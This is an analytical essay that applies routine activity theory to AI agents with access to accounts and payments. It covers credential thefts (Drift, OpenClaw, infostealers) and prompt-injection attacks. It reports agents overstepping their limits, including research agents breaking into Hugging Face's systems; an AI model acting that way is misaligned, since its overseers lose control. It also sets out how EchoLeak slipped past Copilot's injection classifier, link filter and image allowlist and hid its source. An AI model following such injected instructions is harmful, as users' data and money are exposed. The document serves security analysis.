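# AI agents with access to accounts and payments: new targets for crime, or guardians against it?

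## Routine activity theory and agents that hold accounts

An AI agent is an AI system that acts through tools such as a browser, an inbox or a payment service. An assistant is an agent that works for a particular person or organisation. Many assistants now read their users' email, log in to their accounts and spend their money, so they hold or can reach what online thieves want. Routine activity theory, a well-established theory in criminology, holds that a crime occurs when a likely offender meets a suitable target and no capable guardian is present. Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson proposed it in 1979 to explain burglary, robbery and similar crimes, and researchers have since extended it to fraud and hacking.

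Under routine activity theory, an AI assistant can be both a target and a guardian. An assistant with a stored card gives thieves one more place to take money from. But it also reads every email, at any hour, and may notice a forged invoice that its user would have paid. Which effect is larger depends on what the assistant can do and how attackers gain access to it.

### An assistant with an inbox, a browser and a card

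Suppose a user lets an AI assistant read her inbox, open websites where she is already logged in, and pay with a stored card. She asks it to pay the week's bills. The assistant finds an invoice from her plumber in her inbox, opens the payment page, fills in the amount and pays. It sends her a one-line message that the bill is settled, and she may never look at the invoice herself.

Every step depends on a credential, such as a password, that proves to a service that a request is authorised. Another credential is the session cookie, a small piece of data that a website stores in the browser after a login so that the user doesn't have to enter the password again on every page. Someone who copies the cookie to another machine can often continue the session there. Programs identify themselves to one another with keys, which are long secret strings that work much like passwords.

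An OAuth token lets one application act in a user's account on another service without the password. When the user connected the assistant to her mailbox, the mail provider asked for her permission and, once she agreed, issued the assistant a token. The assistant never learns the password, the provider can limit the token to reading mail, and the user can cancel it without affecting anything else. But many tokens work for anyone who presents them, and a user who changes her password because she suspects a break-in may leave the token working.

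A system's attack surface is every point at which an attacker can reach it. For this assistant, that includes the user's laptop, the servers where the assistant's maker stores her tokens, and every message and web page the assistant reads. An attacker who gets onto the laptop can use an infostealer, a type of malware that copies passwords, cookies, tokens and files from an infected device. Infostealers existed before AI agents, and an assistant only adds a few more files worth copying.

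The messages and web pages an agent reads give attackers a newer opening. A language model receives its user's request and the material it is to work on as one run of text, and it has no wholly reliable way to tell the user's instructions from instructions in the material. An attacker can therefore plant instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read, so that the agent serves the attacker. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. A plumber's invoice, for example, might include a line of white text on a white background that gives a new bank account for the firm. The user would see nothing odd, and the agent might pay the thief. Researchers who test agents against such attacks report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in a given test that achieve the attacker's aim. Even a low rate can mean many successful attacks if the attacker can send the same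 email to a hundred thousand inboxes.

In an attack of this kind, the assistant uses its own credentials on the wrong person's behalf, so nobody has to steal them. Programmers call a program a confused deputy when someone who lacks its legitimate authority gets it to use that authority for them. The programmer Norm Hardy coined the term in 1988 for a compiler, a program that translates code. The compiler had permission to write to a protected directory because it kept usage statistics there. A user without that permission asked it to save some output under the name of the billing file in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the bills. It had no way to check whether it was using its own permission or the user's.

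### Empty houses and light televisions

Cohen and Felson's paper, *Social Change and Crime Rate Trends*, sought to explain why reported crime in the United States rose through the 1960s and early 1970s, even as incomes and schooling rose too. Theories that traced crime to deprivation would have predicted a fall in crime. Cohen and Felson proposed that prosperity had created more opportunities for crime by changing where people spent their days and what they owned. Cars let offenders travel further and were also worth stealing. More women went out to work or to college, more people lived alone, and homes stood empty for longer.

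Cohen and Felson argue that a crime requires a likely offender and a suitable target to meet in time and space with no capable guardian present. They took the supply of offenders as given and looked to targets and guardians to explain crime. Felson and Clarke (1998) point out in *Opportunity Makes the Thief*, a guide for the British Home Office, that crime can therefore rise without more offenders or stronger motivation, simply because there are more targets or because offenders can reach them with nobody watching.

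To test the claim about empty homes, Cohen and Felson calculated a household activity ratio. They added the number of working wives who lived with their husbands to the number of households without a married couple, and divided the sum by the number of all households. They used the ratio as a proxy for the share of American homes whose members were most often out. From 1947 to 1974 it moved with the official rates of all five crimes they examined: homicide, rape, aggravated assault, robbery and burglary. But two national series may both rise over a quarter of a century for unrelated reasons, and the ratio cannot show which houses thieves entered. The timing of burglaries is stronger evidence. Daytime burglaries of homes grew from about 16 per cent of all burglaries in 1960 to about 33 per cent in 1975. One would expect this change if the occupants' absence mattered, but not if the cause were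 a general decline in morals.

Goods had also changed. The lightest television Cohen and Felson found on sale weighed 38 pounds in 1960 and 15 pounds in 1970. Felson and Clarke even call the weight of the smallest set sold each year the best predictor of the annual burglary rate.

Criminologists in this tradition write of targets rather than victims because the victim may be absent, as the television's owner normally is when a burglar takes it. Felson and Clarke judge how suitable a target is by its value, inertia, visibility and access, all from the offender's point of view. Value is how much offenders want the target, which can differ from its price. Record shops lose more copies of the latest hit than of an equally priced Beethoven recording, because most thieves would rather have the hit. For household goods, inertia is weight, unless the item has wheels. Visibility is exposure to offenders,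 as when someone leaves valuables by a window. Access covers anything that makes a target easy to get to, such as the layout of the streets or a place near the door.

Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026), in *Deviant Machines*, a study of AI agents that broke rules during training and testing, observe that a leaked credential meets all these tests because it is valuable, has no inertia, is visible and is accessible. They were describing credentials already exposed on the internet. A token that opens only a newsletter subscription is worth little, and one in a well-protected store on a server is neither visible nor easy to reach. All credentials lack inertia, however. A thief who copies a token, unlike one who steals a television, leaves the original in place, so the owner can keep using it and may learn of the theft only from what the thief does next.

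### Who stands guard

In routine activity theory, the guardian is rarely a police officer. Felson and Clarke mention a neighbour, a doorman and a co-worker, who deter offenders by being nearby, often without knowing it. By 1995 the theory had gained two more roles. The first was the handler, described in Felson's *Those Who Discourage Crime*, who restrains potential offenders as a guardian protects targets. The model handler is a parent, whose hold over a child depends on affection and on someone seeing the child misbehave and knowing whose child it is. Big cities and cars weaken that hold by letting young people go where nobody knows them. John Eck, who studied illegal drug markets, added the place manager, who controls the setting, such as a building superintendent, a bus driver or a restaurant manager. To commit a crime, an offender therefore has to escape his handlers and find an unguarded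 target in a place whose manager does not interfere.

Felson ranks people by their responsibility for preventing a crime, and expects those with less responsibility to be less likely to respond and to respond less directly. A student watches her own bag because it is hers. A shop assistant watches the jewellery cabinet because that is her job, which she may lose if things go missing. An accountant from the back office, on her way to lunch, may challenge a suspicious customer though nobody has told her to. A stranger in the shop has no tie to it and no duty to act. Felson allows that offenders cannot always tell who in a crowd might act.

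Online, the place managers are firms, which in the running example include the mail provider, the browser maker and the payment network. *Place Managers and Crime Places* lists four functions of place managers: organising space, regulating conduct, controlling access and acquiring resources. Most of these have fairly clear counterparts on a network. For example, a browser maker can decide whether an agent may open a banking site, and a payment network can decide which merchants may take cards.

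Criminologists who studied guardianship on residential streets broke the word "capable" in the original formula into three parts: a willingness to supervise, an ability to detect potential offenders, and a willingness to intervene when necessary. Someone can therefore be present during a burglary, or even see it happen, without being a capable guardian.

Elffers (2023) argues in *On preventive guardianship* that criminologists have underrated plain presence. If someone steps out of a front door and a would-be bicycle thief walks on for fear of being seen, that person has prevented a theft without even noticing the thief. In a survey of about 4,800 Dutch residents that Elffers cites, the median respondent was at home 70 per cent of the time and kept an eye on the surroundings for a quarter of that time; 13 per cent never did. But a thief outside a window does not know whether the resident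 behind it is attentive, so even inattentive residents deter him. Elffers accepts one limit, which is that very young children cannot pay attention, so their presence does not threaten offenders who know this.

That limit matters a good deal for software. A burglar gets only a glance at a window, but someone planning an injection against a widely sold assistant can often obtain the same assistant, test a hundred wordings in private and send only the one that works. By then he has little uncertainty about how the assistant in the inbox will respond, and a failed email seldom leads anyone to him. Makers could restore some of the uncertainty by changing their models without notice, and mail providers could do so by tracing senders. Otherwise, the assistant's presence probably does little to deter him, and it guards the account only if it detects the attack and then stops.

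### Crime without a shared street

Cohen and Felson assumed that offenders and targets meet in the same place at the same time. Yar (2005) asked whether their theory could still explain crime on computer networks. He concluded that its core concepts carry over to a significant degree, or can be adapted, but that the remaining differences make a simple, wholesale application problematic. Miró-Llinares and Moneva (2020), in *Environmental Criminology and cybercrime*, describe the objection that virtual spaces are volatile and have no distances between them, so nothing online corresponds to living a few streets from a target. The objection also holds that time on a network is disordered, without the fixed sequence of a working day. If so, a theory that explains crime by who is where, and when, would have little basis for explaining crime online.

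Its defenders reply that offender and target still converge. Miró-Llinares and Moneva cite Reyns and colleagues, who argued in 2011 that a network of devices brings the two together even if they are never present at the same time. Miró-Llinares argued that same year that an offender can leave something online for victims to come upon later, when the offender is elsewhere. On this view, a network makes more meetings possible because travel no longer limits them. A phishing email, which tricks its reader into giving up personal data, does nothing until the recipient opens it, just as a thief can do nothing until he is in the same place as the object he wants.

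This work therefore replaces the geographical place with the "cyber place", a spot on a network where people can act without being physically present. Differences between cyber places affect crime much as differences between streets do. Some cyber places are live, while in others people read messages later. A public post has onlookers who may object to it or report it, while a private message has none. People also go to different cyber places for work, shopping and leisure, and so bring different things worth stealing.

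Online activity is less disordered in time than the objection implies. At one large university, the risk of attack on the computer network rose during official business hours, so users' routines still affected the risk. Leukfeldt and Yar (2016), in *Applying routine activity theory to cybercrime*, tested the effects of value, visibility, accessibility and guardianship on a sample of 9,161, and Lemieux and Abouzeid consider the results a partial vindication of the theory. For everyday police work, the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing adds cyberspace as a twelfth environment to a classification by Eck and Clarke, who would have called it a "systems" environment. Collier and Hutchings, in *Cybercrime*, question the contrast between online and offline settings, because digital technology is now so much a part of ordinary life that a separate cyberspace is increasingly hard to distinguish.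 The plumber's invoice is an example, since it begins with a leaking pipe and ends in a bank transfer.

The replies work for assistants on the question of place but are weaker on time. An inbox fits the description of a cyber place well because messages wait there, hardly anyone but the owner looks in, and bills and passwords pass through it. But a person checks her mail at certain times of day, while an assistant may open a message at any hour, seconds after it arrives. When offender and target meet therefore no longer depends on anyone's daily routine, which was the source of some of the theory's best evidence. The part of the theory about targets and guardians is still usable.

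### The assistant as container, instrument and guardian

In the running example, the target is the money on the card. In another attack, it might be the mailbox or the user's account with a shop. The offender is seldom after the assistant itself, which is usually only a way to reach the target.

In some attacks the assistant is like the house in a burglary, because it contains credentials that an attacker can steal and use elsewhere. The analogy understates the danger in one respect. Burglars enter one house at a time, while the company behind an assistant may keep access tokens for thousands of users on the same servers. Miró-Llinares and Moneva describe crime attractors, places such as a jeweller's that draw offenders because they hold many desirable things, and a large store of tokens fits that description. Securing the stored tokens helps more here than making the model more capable,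 because the attacker can steal them without interacting with the assistant.

The white text on the invoice makes the assistant an instrument of the crime, a confused deputy that pays with the user's card from her own logged-in session. This can make later guardians less effective. A bank that looks for strangers using stolen card numbers, or for logins from unfamiliar devices, may not flag a payment that the customer's own software made in her browser.

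The assistant may instead be the guardian. It could compare the account number on the invoice with the one on last year's and ask the user about any difference before it pays. It is better able to detect fraud than the user in some ways, because it reads every line, including white text, and does not get bored. Legal writing on South Africa's cybercrime statute has already suggested machine learning for guardian functions that a human could not perform. The assistant's willingness to intervene depends on how the maker trained the model and what the user allows it to do. In Felson's ranking, the AI assistant is closest to the shop assistant at the jewellery cabinet, because someone has assigned it the task. But the shop assistant stays alert partly for fear of dismissal, which does not apply to software. If anyone has a similar incentive, it is the company that sells the AI assistant, and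 the strength of that incentive depends on who bears the loss.

An agent can hold several of these positions at once. An assistant that pays the week's bills stores the token for the mailbox, checks one invoice for signs of fraud, and may obey an instruction hidden in the next. The thief probably has no handler, because he works where nobody recognises him, as Felson's young people could once they had cars. More of the prevention therefore falls to guardians and place managers.

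Delegation also changes the user's own position, and this is the closest parallel with 1979. Before she had an assistant, she opened each invoice because she had to pay it. She was not looking for fraud, but she saw the sender's name and the amount, and she might have paused if a plumber had suddenly moved his account abroad. She guarded her money as a by-product of the chore, just as people who spent the day at home guarded their televisions without meaning to. When she hands over the chore, she stops keeping watch, though her money is still in the account.

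How much protection a user loses by handing her bills to an assistant depends on how closely she checked them herself. Elffers's Dutch respondents were at home most of the time but attentive for only a fraction of it, and a person who pays her bills late at night may do no better. The assistant also provides some oversight, so its attention should be compared with the attention this user would really have given. An assistant that misses one forged invoice in fifty is a poor guardian for a careful bookkeeper but perhaps a good one for someone who pays every invoice that arrives.

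### Agents as offenders, and what to ask of each case

Criminologists have studied AI less often as a target or guardian than in other roles. Lemieux and Abouzeid note that earlier work treated AI mainly as a tool of human offenders. Their own study, like much recent writing on the subject, treats the AI system as the offender. They coded 18 incidents from 2026 in which agents overstepped their limits, leaving out cases in which a human directed the misuse. In the largest, agents from an OpenAI research model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The handler was missing, because no monitor was checking the agents' reasoning. The place manager was lax, because an internal software repository gave the agents a way onto the internet. Hugging Face's security software detected signs of an attack but failed to summon the staff on call, and Lemieux and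 Abouzeid class it as a guardian that was present but not capable.

They present this as a correspondence between the theory's structure and the record, and say that it is not a causal test. Applying the theory to thefts in which the agent is the container, the instrument or the guardian calls for similar caution. This application is an interpretation that extends, by analogy, a theory Cohen and Felson tested on burglaries and assaults. It is useful if it distinguishes between cases grouped together as "AI agent hacked".

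A routine activity analysis of each case has to identify the target, the offender, and which guardians failed or held. A theft of tokens from a company's server and a fraudulent payment by a hijacked assistant may both be reported as attacks on agents, but they have different targets and different defences would have stopped them. The offender in most thefts is a person, who may never have touched the victim's machine. An agent can also overstep without anyone directing it, in which case the agent is the offender and its developer is the handler. The possible guardians include the assistant, the user, the bank and the firm that runs the platform. When an attack fails, it matters which of them stopped it, because a bank blocking a payment does not show that the assistant resisted the trick.

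The last question is whether the same loss could have happened without an agent. If the thief could have sent the forged invoice straight to the user and she would have paid it, the assistant created no new opportunity for crime, though it did miss a chance to prevent the fraud. A loss that depended on an instruction hidden in white text is different, because the user could not have read or followed it.

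## Stolen agent credentials: the Drift and OpenClaw thefts

An attacker who can copy an agent's credentials doesn't need to trick its model. In August 2025 thieves took tokens from the company behind Drift, an AI chat agent, and in February 2026 malware copied the files of an OpenClaw AI assistant from its user's computer. Neither theft involved a language model reading a malicious instruction or making a bad decision, so they are a good test of whether agents create new opportunities for crime or just hold credentials that thieves already wanted.

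### Drift: one store of tokens, hundreds of companies

Drift, an AI chat agent owned by the sales software firm Salesloft, handles sales enquiries for the companies that install it. Many of these companies connect it to Salesforce, where they keep records of their clients, deals and support requests. Salesforce then issues an OAuth token, which Drift stores on its own servers. Austin Larsen, an analyst at Google, told CyberScoop that the theft of these tokens had potentially affected more than 700 organisations (*Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*).

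CyberScoop later reported that Salesloft had traced the attack to its account on GitHub, a site where programmers store code. The thieves, a group that Google tracks as UNC6395, had access to the account as early as March 2025, and by June they had downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated jobs. They then entered Drift's systems on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's rented computing service, and copied the tokens that connected Drift to its customers' other systems. Tyler McLellan, another Google analyst, said a single token stolen from Salesloft had given the group access to the tokens of any organisation linked to Drift.

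Salesforce verified the administrator's login, including any second factor such as a code on a phone, when the customer connected Drift. It does not repeat that check with each request, so the tokens worked without a password. An access token usually expires soon, but the application can use a longer-lived refresh token to get a new access token. KELA, a threat intelligence firm, notes that the thieves also had refresh tokens, which let them renew their access throughout the campaign.

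*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) dates the thefts from 8 August 2025 to at least 18 August. The thieves used a Python program to automate the theft from each organisation. Its first queries only counted the records of each type, such as accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases. Another query listed the 20 active users who had logged in most recently, with their names, job titles and phone numbers. A further query fetched up to 10,000 support cases at once.

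The group then searched the copied data for more credentials: passwords, AWS access keys and tokens for Snowflake, a service where companies store and analyse data. Support cases are a good place to look because customers who ask for technical help may include a key in the ticket, as Help Net Security's *Salesloft Drift data breach* points out. Long-term AWS keys are also easy to find in a large body of text because their identifiers start with AKIA.

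Losses varied among the organisations connected to Drift. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found that the attacker first looked around its data on 9 August, returned on 13 August and took the data on 17 August, according to UpGuard. The software company Elastic found its Salesforce records untouched but one email account exposed through a separate Drift connection to email. Google confirmed that the thieves had used tokens for that connection on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of accounts. They could reach only accounts specifically linked to Drift, not the rest of a company's mail. The figure of 700 therefore counts organisations at risk. The number that lost data may be lower, and Salesforce spoke of a "small number of customers".

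On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens, and Google said the attacks then stopped. Salesforce also removed Drift from its app marketplace. In the terms of routine activity theory, the two companies acted as place managers, cutting off access through Drift for every customer at once, including those who did not yet know of the theft. But they could not recover the copied records, and an AWS key in a stolen support ticket would keep working until its owner replaced it. As of late August, Google's incident response firm, Mandiant, had not seen further use of the stolen credentials in its current investigations.

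The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, argues that the thefts were not stopped sooner because the thieves' requests looked like those of legitimate integrations and scripts. A bank would notice a customer who made thousands of enquiries an hour, but companies expect that of connected software. The disguise was still far from perfect. Many of the network addresses that Larsen and colleagues list belong to Tor, a network that hides where its users are, and Drift's servers had no obvious reason to connect through it. Some of the requests also carried the label "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher". Salesforce's logs recorded the activity and remained intact when the thieves deleted query jobs to cover their tracks. A guardian would therefore have had the records it needed, although the odd entries are easier to pick out once one knows about the theft.

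A sales plug-in without AI that held the same tokens would have been just as useful to the thieves. Cory Michal, security chief at AppOmni, told CyberScoop that stolen OAuth tokens and links between cloud services had long been a blind spot for most companies, but that the scale and discipline of this campaign surprised him.

A later breach at Context.ai, which makes an AI tool for office work, has much the same structure. Trend Micro's timeline begins around February 2026, when an infostealer called Lumma infected an employee's computer. About a month later, an attacker entered Context.ai's AWS environment and took its users' OAuth tokens. The attacker used one token to get into the Google account of an employee at Vercel, a web hosting company, and from there moved into Vercel's internal systems. TechNadu's *Vercel Investigation Discovers More Compromised Accounts in Context.ai Breach*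 quotes Vercel as saying that the compromise could affect hundreds of the tool's users across many organisations. Trend Micro lists the infection as confirmed, but TechNadu describes it only as a likely origin of the breach.

### OpenClaw: an assistant's files on a laptop

OpenClaw is an AI assistant that runs on the user's own computer, where it can read files, log in to email and messaging applications and use online services. Its credentials are therefore stored on the user's disk. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infostealer Targets OpenClaw to Loot Victim's Digital Life* also mentions insecure default settings and secrets stored as plain text. An infostealer copied one user's OpenClaw folder on 13 February 2026, the date given in Paubox's *First infostealer malware caught stealing OpenClaw AI agent credentials*. Hudson Rock, which tracks infostealer infections, found the theft and described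 the files.

The main settings file, openclaw.json, held the user's email address, the location of the assistant's working folder and a gateway token. The gateway is the part of OpenClaw that accepts requests and passes them to the assistant. A thief with the token could pose as the user's own software and give the assistant orders without having to hide them in an invoice. The thief could do this remotely only if the gateway was reachable from the internet. Some users leave their gateway exposed, but a home router normally blocks such connections.

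A second file, device.json, held a pair of cryptographic keys. OpenClaw signs messages with the private key to prove that they come from the user's device. Hudson Rock considers this perhaps the most serious loss. A thief with the key could sign messages as the victim's device, and might then pass checks that admit only known devices and get into encrypted logs or connected cloud services.

The remaining files contained ordinary text. The file soul.md held instructions for the assistant's behaviour, including to be "bold with internal actions" such as reading and organising. AGENTS.md and MEMORY.md kept context from one session to the next. Hudson Rock expects such files to include daily logs, private messages and calendar entries, though it infers this partly from the instructions in soul.md. Such notes could be more useful to a fraudster than a password. If the assistant from the earlier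 example had kept them, he might learn who the user's plumber is, what she usually pays and which week she will be away.

Hudson Rock documented that the files were copied, but it does not report that anyone used the token or the keys. Its account of what a thief could do with the files is a risk assessment, made partly by its own AI system.

The malware was not built for OpenClaw. Alon Gal, Hudson Rock's chief technology officer, told The Hacker News (2026) that it was probably a variant of Vidar, an infostealer sold to criminals since 2018. It ran a general routine that collected files by type and folder name. Cybersecurity Help's *Infostealer malware targets OpenClaw AI agent files in first documented attack* adds that the routine also looked for words such as "token" and "private key". Hudson Rock gives ".openclaw" as an example of a folder name that such a routine picks up, so someone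 may have added that name to the list. The malware had no component for interpreting OpenClaw's files.

### Infostealers that now look for agents by name

Hudson Rock predicted that the makers of infostealers would soon write modules for AI agents, and within months many had at least added agents to the list of targets their malware searches for. *Infostealers Have Found a New Target*, written by Rubín for the security company Gen Digital, examines the collection rules of recent infostealers. The malware family Amatera looks for data from the coding agents Cline and Continue, and the family Remus looks for data from Claude, Cursor and OpenCode. Over three months, Gen's software detected these two families on the machines of tens of thousands of its users. Rubín warns that some users may be counted under both families and that a detection does not mean the infection succeeded. Gen also found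 more than 5,000 samples in 30 days of a third family, CallbackBeaver, which targets Cursor and Claude.

Early versions of the infostealer Aoki, which appeared in 2026, took data from browsers, cryptocurrency wallets and password managers, but not from AI tools. Coker (2026), in *New Aoki Infostealer Targets AI Coding Assistant Credentials*, reports that the security firm Symantec found newer versions also take Claude and ChatGPT cookies, settings files from OpenAI's Codex, and tokens for GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Gemini.

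The target lists alone are weak evidence for Symantec's conclusion that criminals now value AI credentials as highly as payment cards and cryptocurrency wallets, because thieves can easily add targets they don't value much. Rubín explains that many infostealers receive their collection rules over the internet, so an operator can add an agent by typing in one more folder path, and machines that are already infected will start sending its files. An agent that no infostealer looks for today may therefore be on the lists next week.

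How thieves use the credentials is better evidence. In the late summer of 2026, Anthropic warned some users of its assistant Claude that someone had copied their login sessions with common infostealers and was using up their paid allowance. Anthropic signed out the stolen sessions and removed the users' stored cards. It had no reason to believe the malware was related to Claude. Arntz (2026), in *Infostealers are hijacking Claude accounts at users' expense*, notes that a thief could also spend any prepaid credit, and trigger further purchases if the user had switched on automatic top-ups. Okta, a company that manages logins for businesses, lists three recent cases of AI theft, with losses of nearly $1 million, $600,000 in credits and $25,000.

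In these cases the thieves wanted access to the model itself. Running a model costs money, and thieves can resell the access. Agents have made this kind of theft more profitable because they use far more computing than a person typing questions. But a chatbot subscription is still worth stealing for its usage allowance even if it isn't connected to anything else, such as an inbox or a stored card.

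Some malware changes an agent's instructions or uses the agent to steal, rather than only copying its files. The security firm Tenable found that Mini Shai-Hulud, a worm that spreads through the public libraries from which programmers download code, searches for the configuration files of AI coding tools by name and rewrites them. The altered files then give the assistant the attacker's instructions each time the developer opens a project. In the Nx attack of 2025, malicious software packages ran the AI tools already installed on developers' machines to help search for secrets. Ganesan (2026) reports in *Agent Authenticator* that the attack took 2,349 credentials from 1,079 machines. Because the agents helped carry out this theft, a model that refused to search could have limited it.

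### How much of the stolen data belongs to agents

*Infostealers Harvest 1.7 Billion Credentials in Six Months* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the threat intelligence company Flashpoint counted 7.4 million devices infected with infostealers in the first half of 2026, 27 per cent more than in the previous six months. Flashpoint also counted 1.7 billion stolen credentials, about 230 per device. Over the same period, Gen's software detected infostealers on the machines of 3.3 million of its users. Both companies sell protection against this malware and count in different ways, so their figures are best taken as a guide to scale. *124M Passwords Exposed as Infostealer Malware Hits Millions of Devices* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that Have I Been Pwned, a free service that tells people whether their passwords have leaked, added 124 million passwords from infostealer logs in June 2026.

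Okta's study shows most clearly how much of this concerns AI. Criminals sell stolen data in bundles called logs, one for each infected machine, and give some away to attract buyers. Okta counted the login tokens for various providers in a free batch of logs, taken from 5,871 machines, that appeared on the messaging service Telegram on 2 August 2026.

| Provider | Machines with a token | Share of all machines | Tokens not yet expired |
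|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 4,144 | 70.6% | 9,213 of 9,829 |
| Microsoft | 1,753 | 29.9% | 1,763 of 2,491 |
| Anthropic | 404 | 6.9% | 164 of 561 |
| Amazon | 245 | 4.2% | 254 of 349 |
| Cursor | 26 | 0.4% | 16 of 32 |

Okta concludes that most of the infected machines held AI-related session tokens, but that is true only if a Google or Microsoft login counts as AI-related. Both companies use one login for all their services, so a token that opens Gemini may belong to someone who only reads Gmail. Among the providers that sell mainly AI, Anthropic has the highest share in the table, at 6.9 per cent. OpenAI is missing because it uses a different token format, for which Okta gives no count of machines. The only product in the table made chiefly for agents is the coding tool Cursor, which appears on 26 machines. Okta also found 24 working keys for AI services. The batch was a free sample and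 may not resemble the logs that criminals sell, since a vendor has reason to keep the best for paying customers.

The cloud security company Wiz reached a similar figure by a different method, counting the keys, tokens and other secrets found on infected machines. IntelFusions' *AWS keys top the secrets infostealers steal, Wiz finds* (2026) reports that AWS credentials made up 46 per cent, Google Cloud 13 per cent, GitHub about 10 per cent and AI platforms about 5 per cent, mostly OpenAI keys.

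Larger totals for stolen AI accounts are weaker evidence about agents than they may seem. SOCRadar's *The AI Agent Credential Crisis* (2026) found more than 3.1 million stolen OpenAI records in logs from 2025, more than 15 times as many as for any other AI platform it examined. But that number includes ChatGPT passwords that people had saved in their browsers. The pattern over the year also suggests that few of the thieves were looking for AI accounts in particular. Thefts fell by 42 per cent between the first and third quarters, after police disrupted Lumma, then the most widely used infostealer, and had largely recovered by the end of the year. SOCRadar adds that the countries with the most victims were those with many internet users rather than the largest markets for AI.

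Police action continued in June 2026, when a joint operation against three malware networks recovered 27 million stolen login credentials, according to Fadilpašić (2026), in *'27 million stolen login credentials have been recovered'*. That is equal to less than 2 per cent of Flashpoint's total for the half-year.

By these measures, AI services account for about 5 to 7 per cent of what infostealers take, and agents that act on a user's behalf account for an unknown but probably smaller share. But the measures classify a credential by the service it opens. A coding agent often works with its user's AWS keys and GitHub tokens, which Wiz would count under Amazon and GitHub, and nobody seems to have measured how many of the stolen ones were on the machine because of an agent.

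Stolen credentials were also the starting point in only 9 per cent of the break-ins that Mandiant investigated in 2025, while attackers exploited software flaws in 32 per cent, according to SecurityWeek. In Google's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), Mandiant writes that it does not consider 2025 the year in which breaches resulted directly from AI, and that human and systemic failures still cause the vast majority of successful intrusions.

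### What agents add to an ordinary theft

The main argument that AI agents give criminals a larger target is that agents gather so much access in one place. According to SOCRadar, a coding agent may during a working session hold tokens for code repositories, cloud keys, database passwords and links to services such as Slack. But Ganesan observes that agents usually inherit credentials already on the developer's machine, and an infostealer that copies the browser's data and the cloud keys takes those with or without an agent.

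An agent adds to what a thief can steal when its user creates new credentials for it. This happens often with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 MCP servers, the programs that provide these connections. Of these, 88 per cent needed credentials and 53 per cent relied on fixed keys or personal access tokens, while only 8.5 per cent used OAuth. A user who connects her assistant to a calendar, a database and a ticketing system may leave three reusable keys in one settings file. Rubín cautions that stealing such a file does not give a thief access to every service it names, because some connections use short-lived credentials or ask the user to approve each login.

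Access is even more concentrated on the servers of companies that run agents, as it was at Drift. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes a similar risk with LiteLLM, software that passes a company's requests to various AI models. One installation can hold keys for OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft's Azure and Google's Gemini, and may also have access to internal systems. Sales plug-ins and password managers similarly concentrated access before AI agents existed. But an agent becomes more useful as it reaches more accounts, so its maker and users have a reason to keep adding connections.

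Long-lived tokens are not unique to agents either. IntelFusions notes that Google Cloud refresh tokens generally work until an administrator revokes them, and that AWS login tokens typically last up to 90 days. But agents make such tokens harder to avoid. For human users, the best protection against stolen passwords is the passkey, a cryptographic key that stays on the user's device and works only when the user approves the login, for example with a fingerprint. An assistant that pays bills while its user is asleep can't get that approval, so whoever sets it up has to give it a credential that works without anyone present. A thief can usually use such a credential too, though limiting its scope and lifetime can reduce the damage.

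An assistant's memory is the most distinctive new target for thieves. Thieves could already learn about a victim from a stolen mailbox, and the Drift thieves found keys in support tickets. An agent's notes save them much of that reading, and many users would never have written such notes themselves. Rubín points out that a coding agent's transcripts can show how a company's software fits together, what is wrong with it and who works on it, which an attacker might otherwise spend days finding out. The theft of a memory is also harder to remedy. The OpenClaw user could replace the gateway token and device keys, much as Salesforce cancelled Drift's tokens, but could do nothing about a copied record of private messages and plans.

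## Hidden instructions in emails and calendar invitations: Microsoft 365 Copilot and Comet

Indirect prompt injection requires only a message that the assistant will read. The attacker doesn't have to break into a company's servers, as the thieves in the Drift case did, or get an infostealer running on the victim's machine. In June 2025 Aim Labs, then the research arm of the security company Aim Security, disclosed that an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak its user's files. In March 2026 Zenity Labs, which belongs to another security company, showed that a calendar invitation could make Perplexity's Comet browser expose files on a user's computer and passwords in a 1Password vault. The researchers built both attacks themselves and told the vendors before publishing.

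### EchoLeak: an email that Copilot followed

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant for office workers. When an employee asks it a question, it searches her mailbox, stored files, Teams chats and the company's internal sites, then gives a language model the question and the most relevant passages. Outsiders cannot use a company's Copilot, but they can email its staff, and Copilot searched those emails too.

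Aim called its attack EchoLeak. Ravia (2025) explains in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* that the email contained instructions to pick out the most sensitive information in the model's context and add it to a web address on the attacker's server. The email had no effect until the employee asked a question that led Copilot to retrieve it. To make retrieval more likely, Aim wrote a long email with sections on many office subjects, such as onboarding and leave, and repeated the instructions in each. Aim did not know exactly how Copilot's search worked, but Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics.

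Researchers call this a zero-click attack because the victim does not have to open the email or click on anything. She does have to use Copilot, but in their case study *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) assume only that she occasionally asks it for something like a summary of her recent emails, as any Copilot user is likely to do.

Getting the data out was harder, because Copilot could not send email by itself and could only write an answer on the employee's screen. Aim therefore had it put an image in the answer, with the stolen text added to the end of the image's address. To display the image, the employee's browser would request it from that address, and whoever ran the server there could read the text.

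One of Microsoft's defences was a classifier, a program trained to recognise injected instructions, which checked content before it reached the model. Aim worded the email as an ordinary request to the employee, without mentioning AI, and the classifier let it through. Copilot also removed links and images that pointed to outside sites, but its filter missed those written in a less common notation that lists the address separately.

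The browser loaded images on Copilot's page only from a list of approved sites, which would have blocked a direct request to the attacker's server, but the list included a Microsoft Teams service that fetched any address it received. The request went to Microsoft's server, which passed it on to the attacker's. The last safeguard was that Copilot usually cited its sources, which might have drawn the employee's attention to a strange email. In the email, Aim asked the reader not to refer to it, for compliance reasons, and Copilot did not cite it. According to Reddy and Gujral, the victim would have seen what looked like a broken image.

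Two of these failures, the incomplete link filter and the overly permissive Teams service, were ordinary programming oversights that engineers can find and fix. The others are harder to fix because they depend on how a model interprets language. Ravia notes that the instructions could easily seem meant for a human reader, so a stricter classifier might also block a lot of real office mail.

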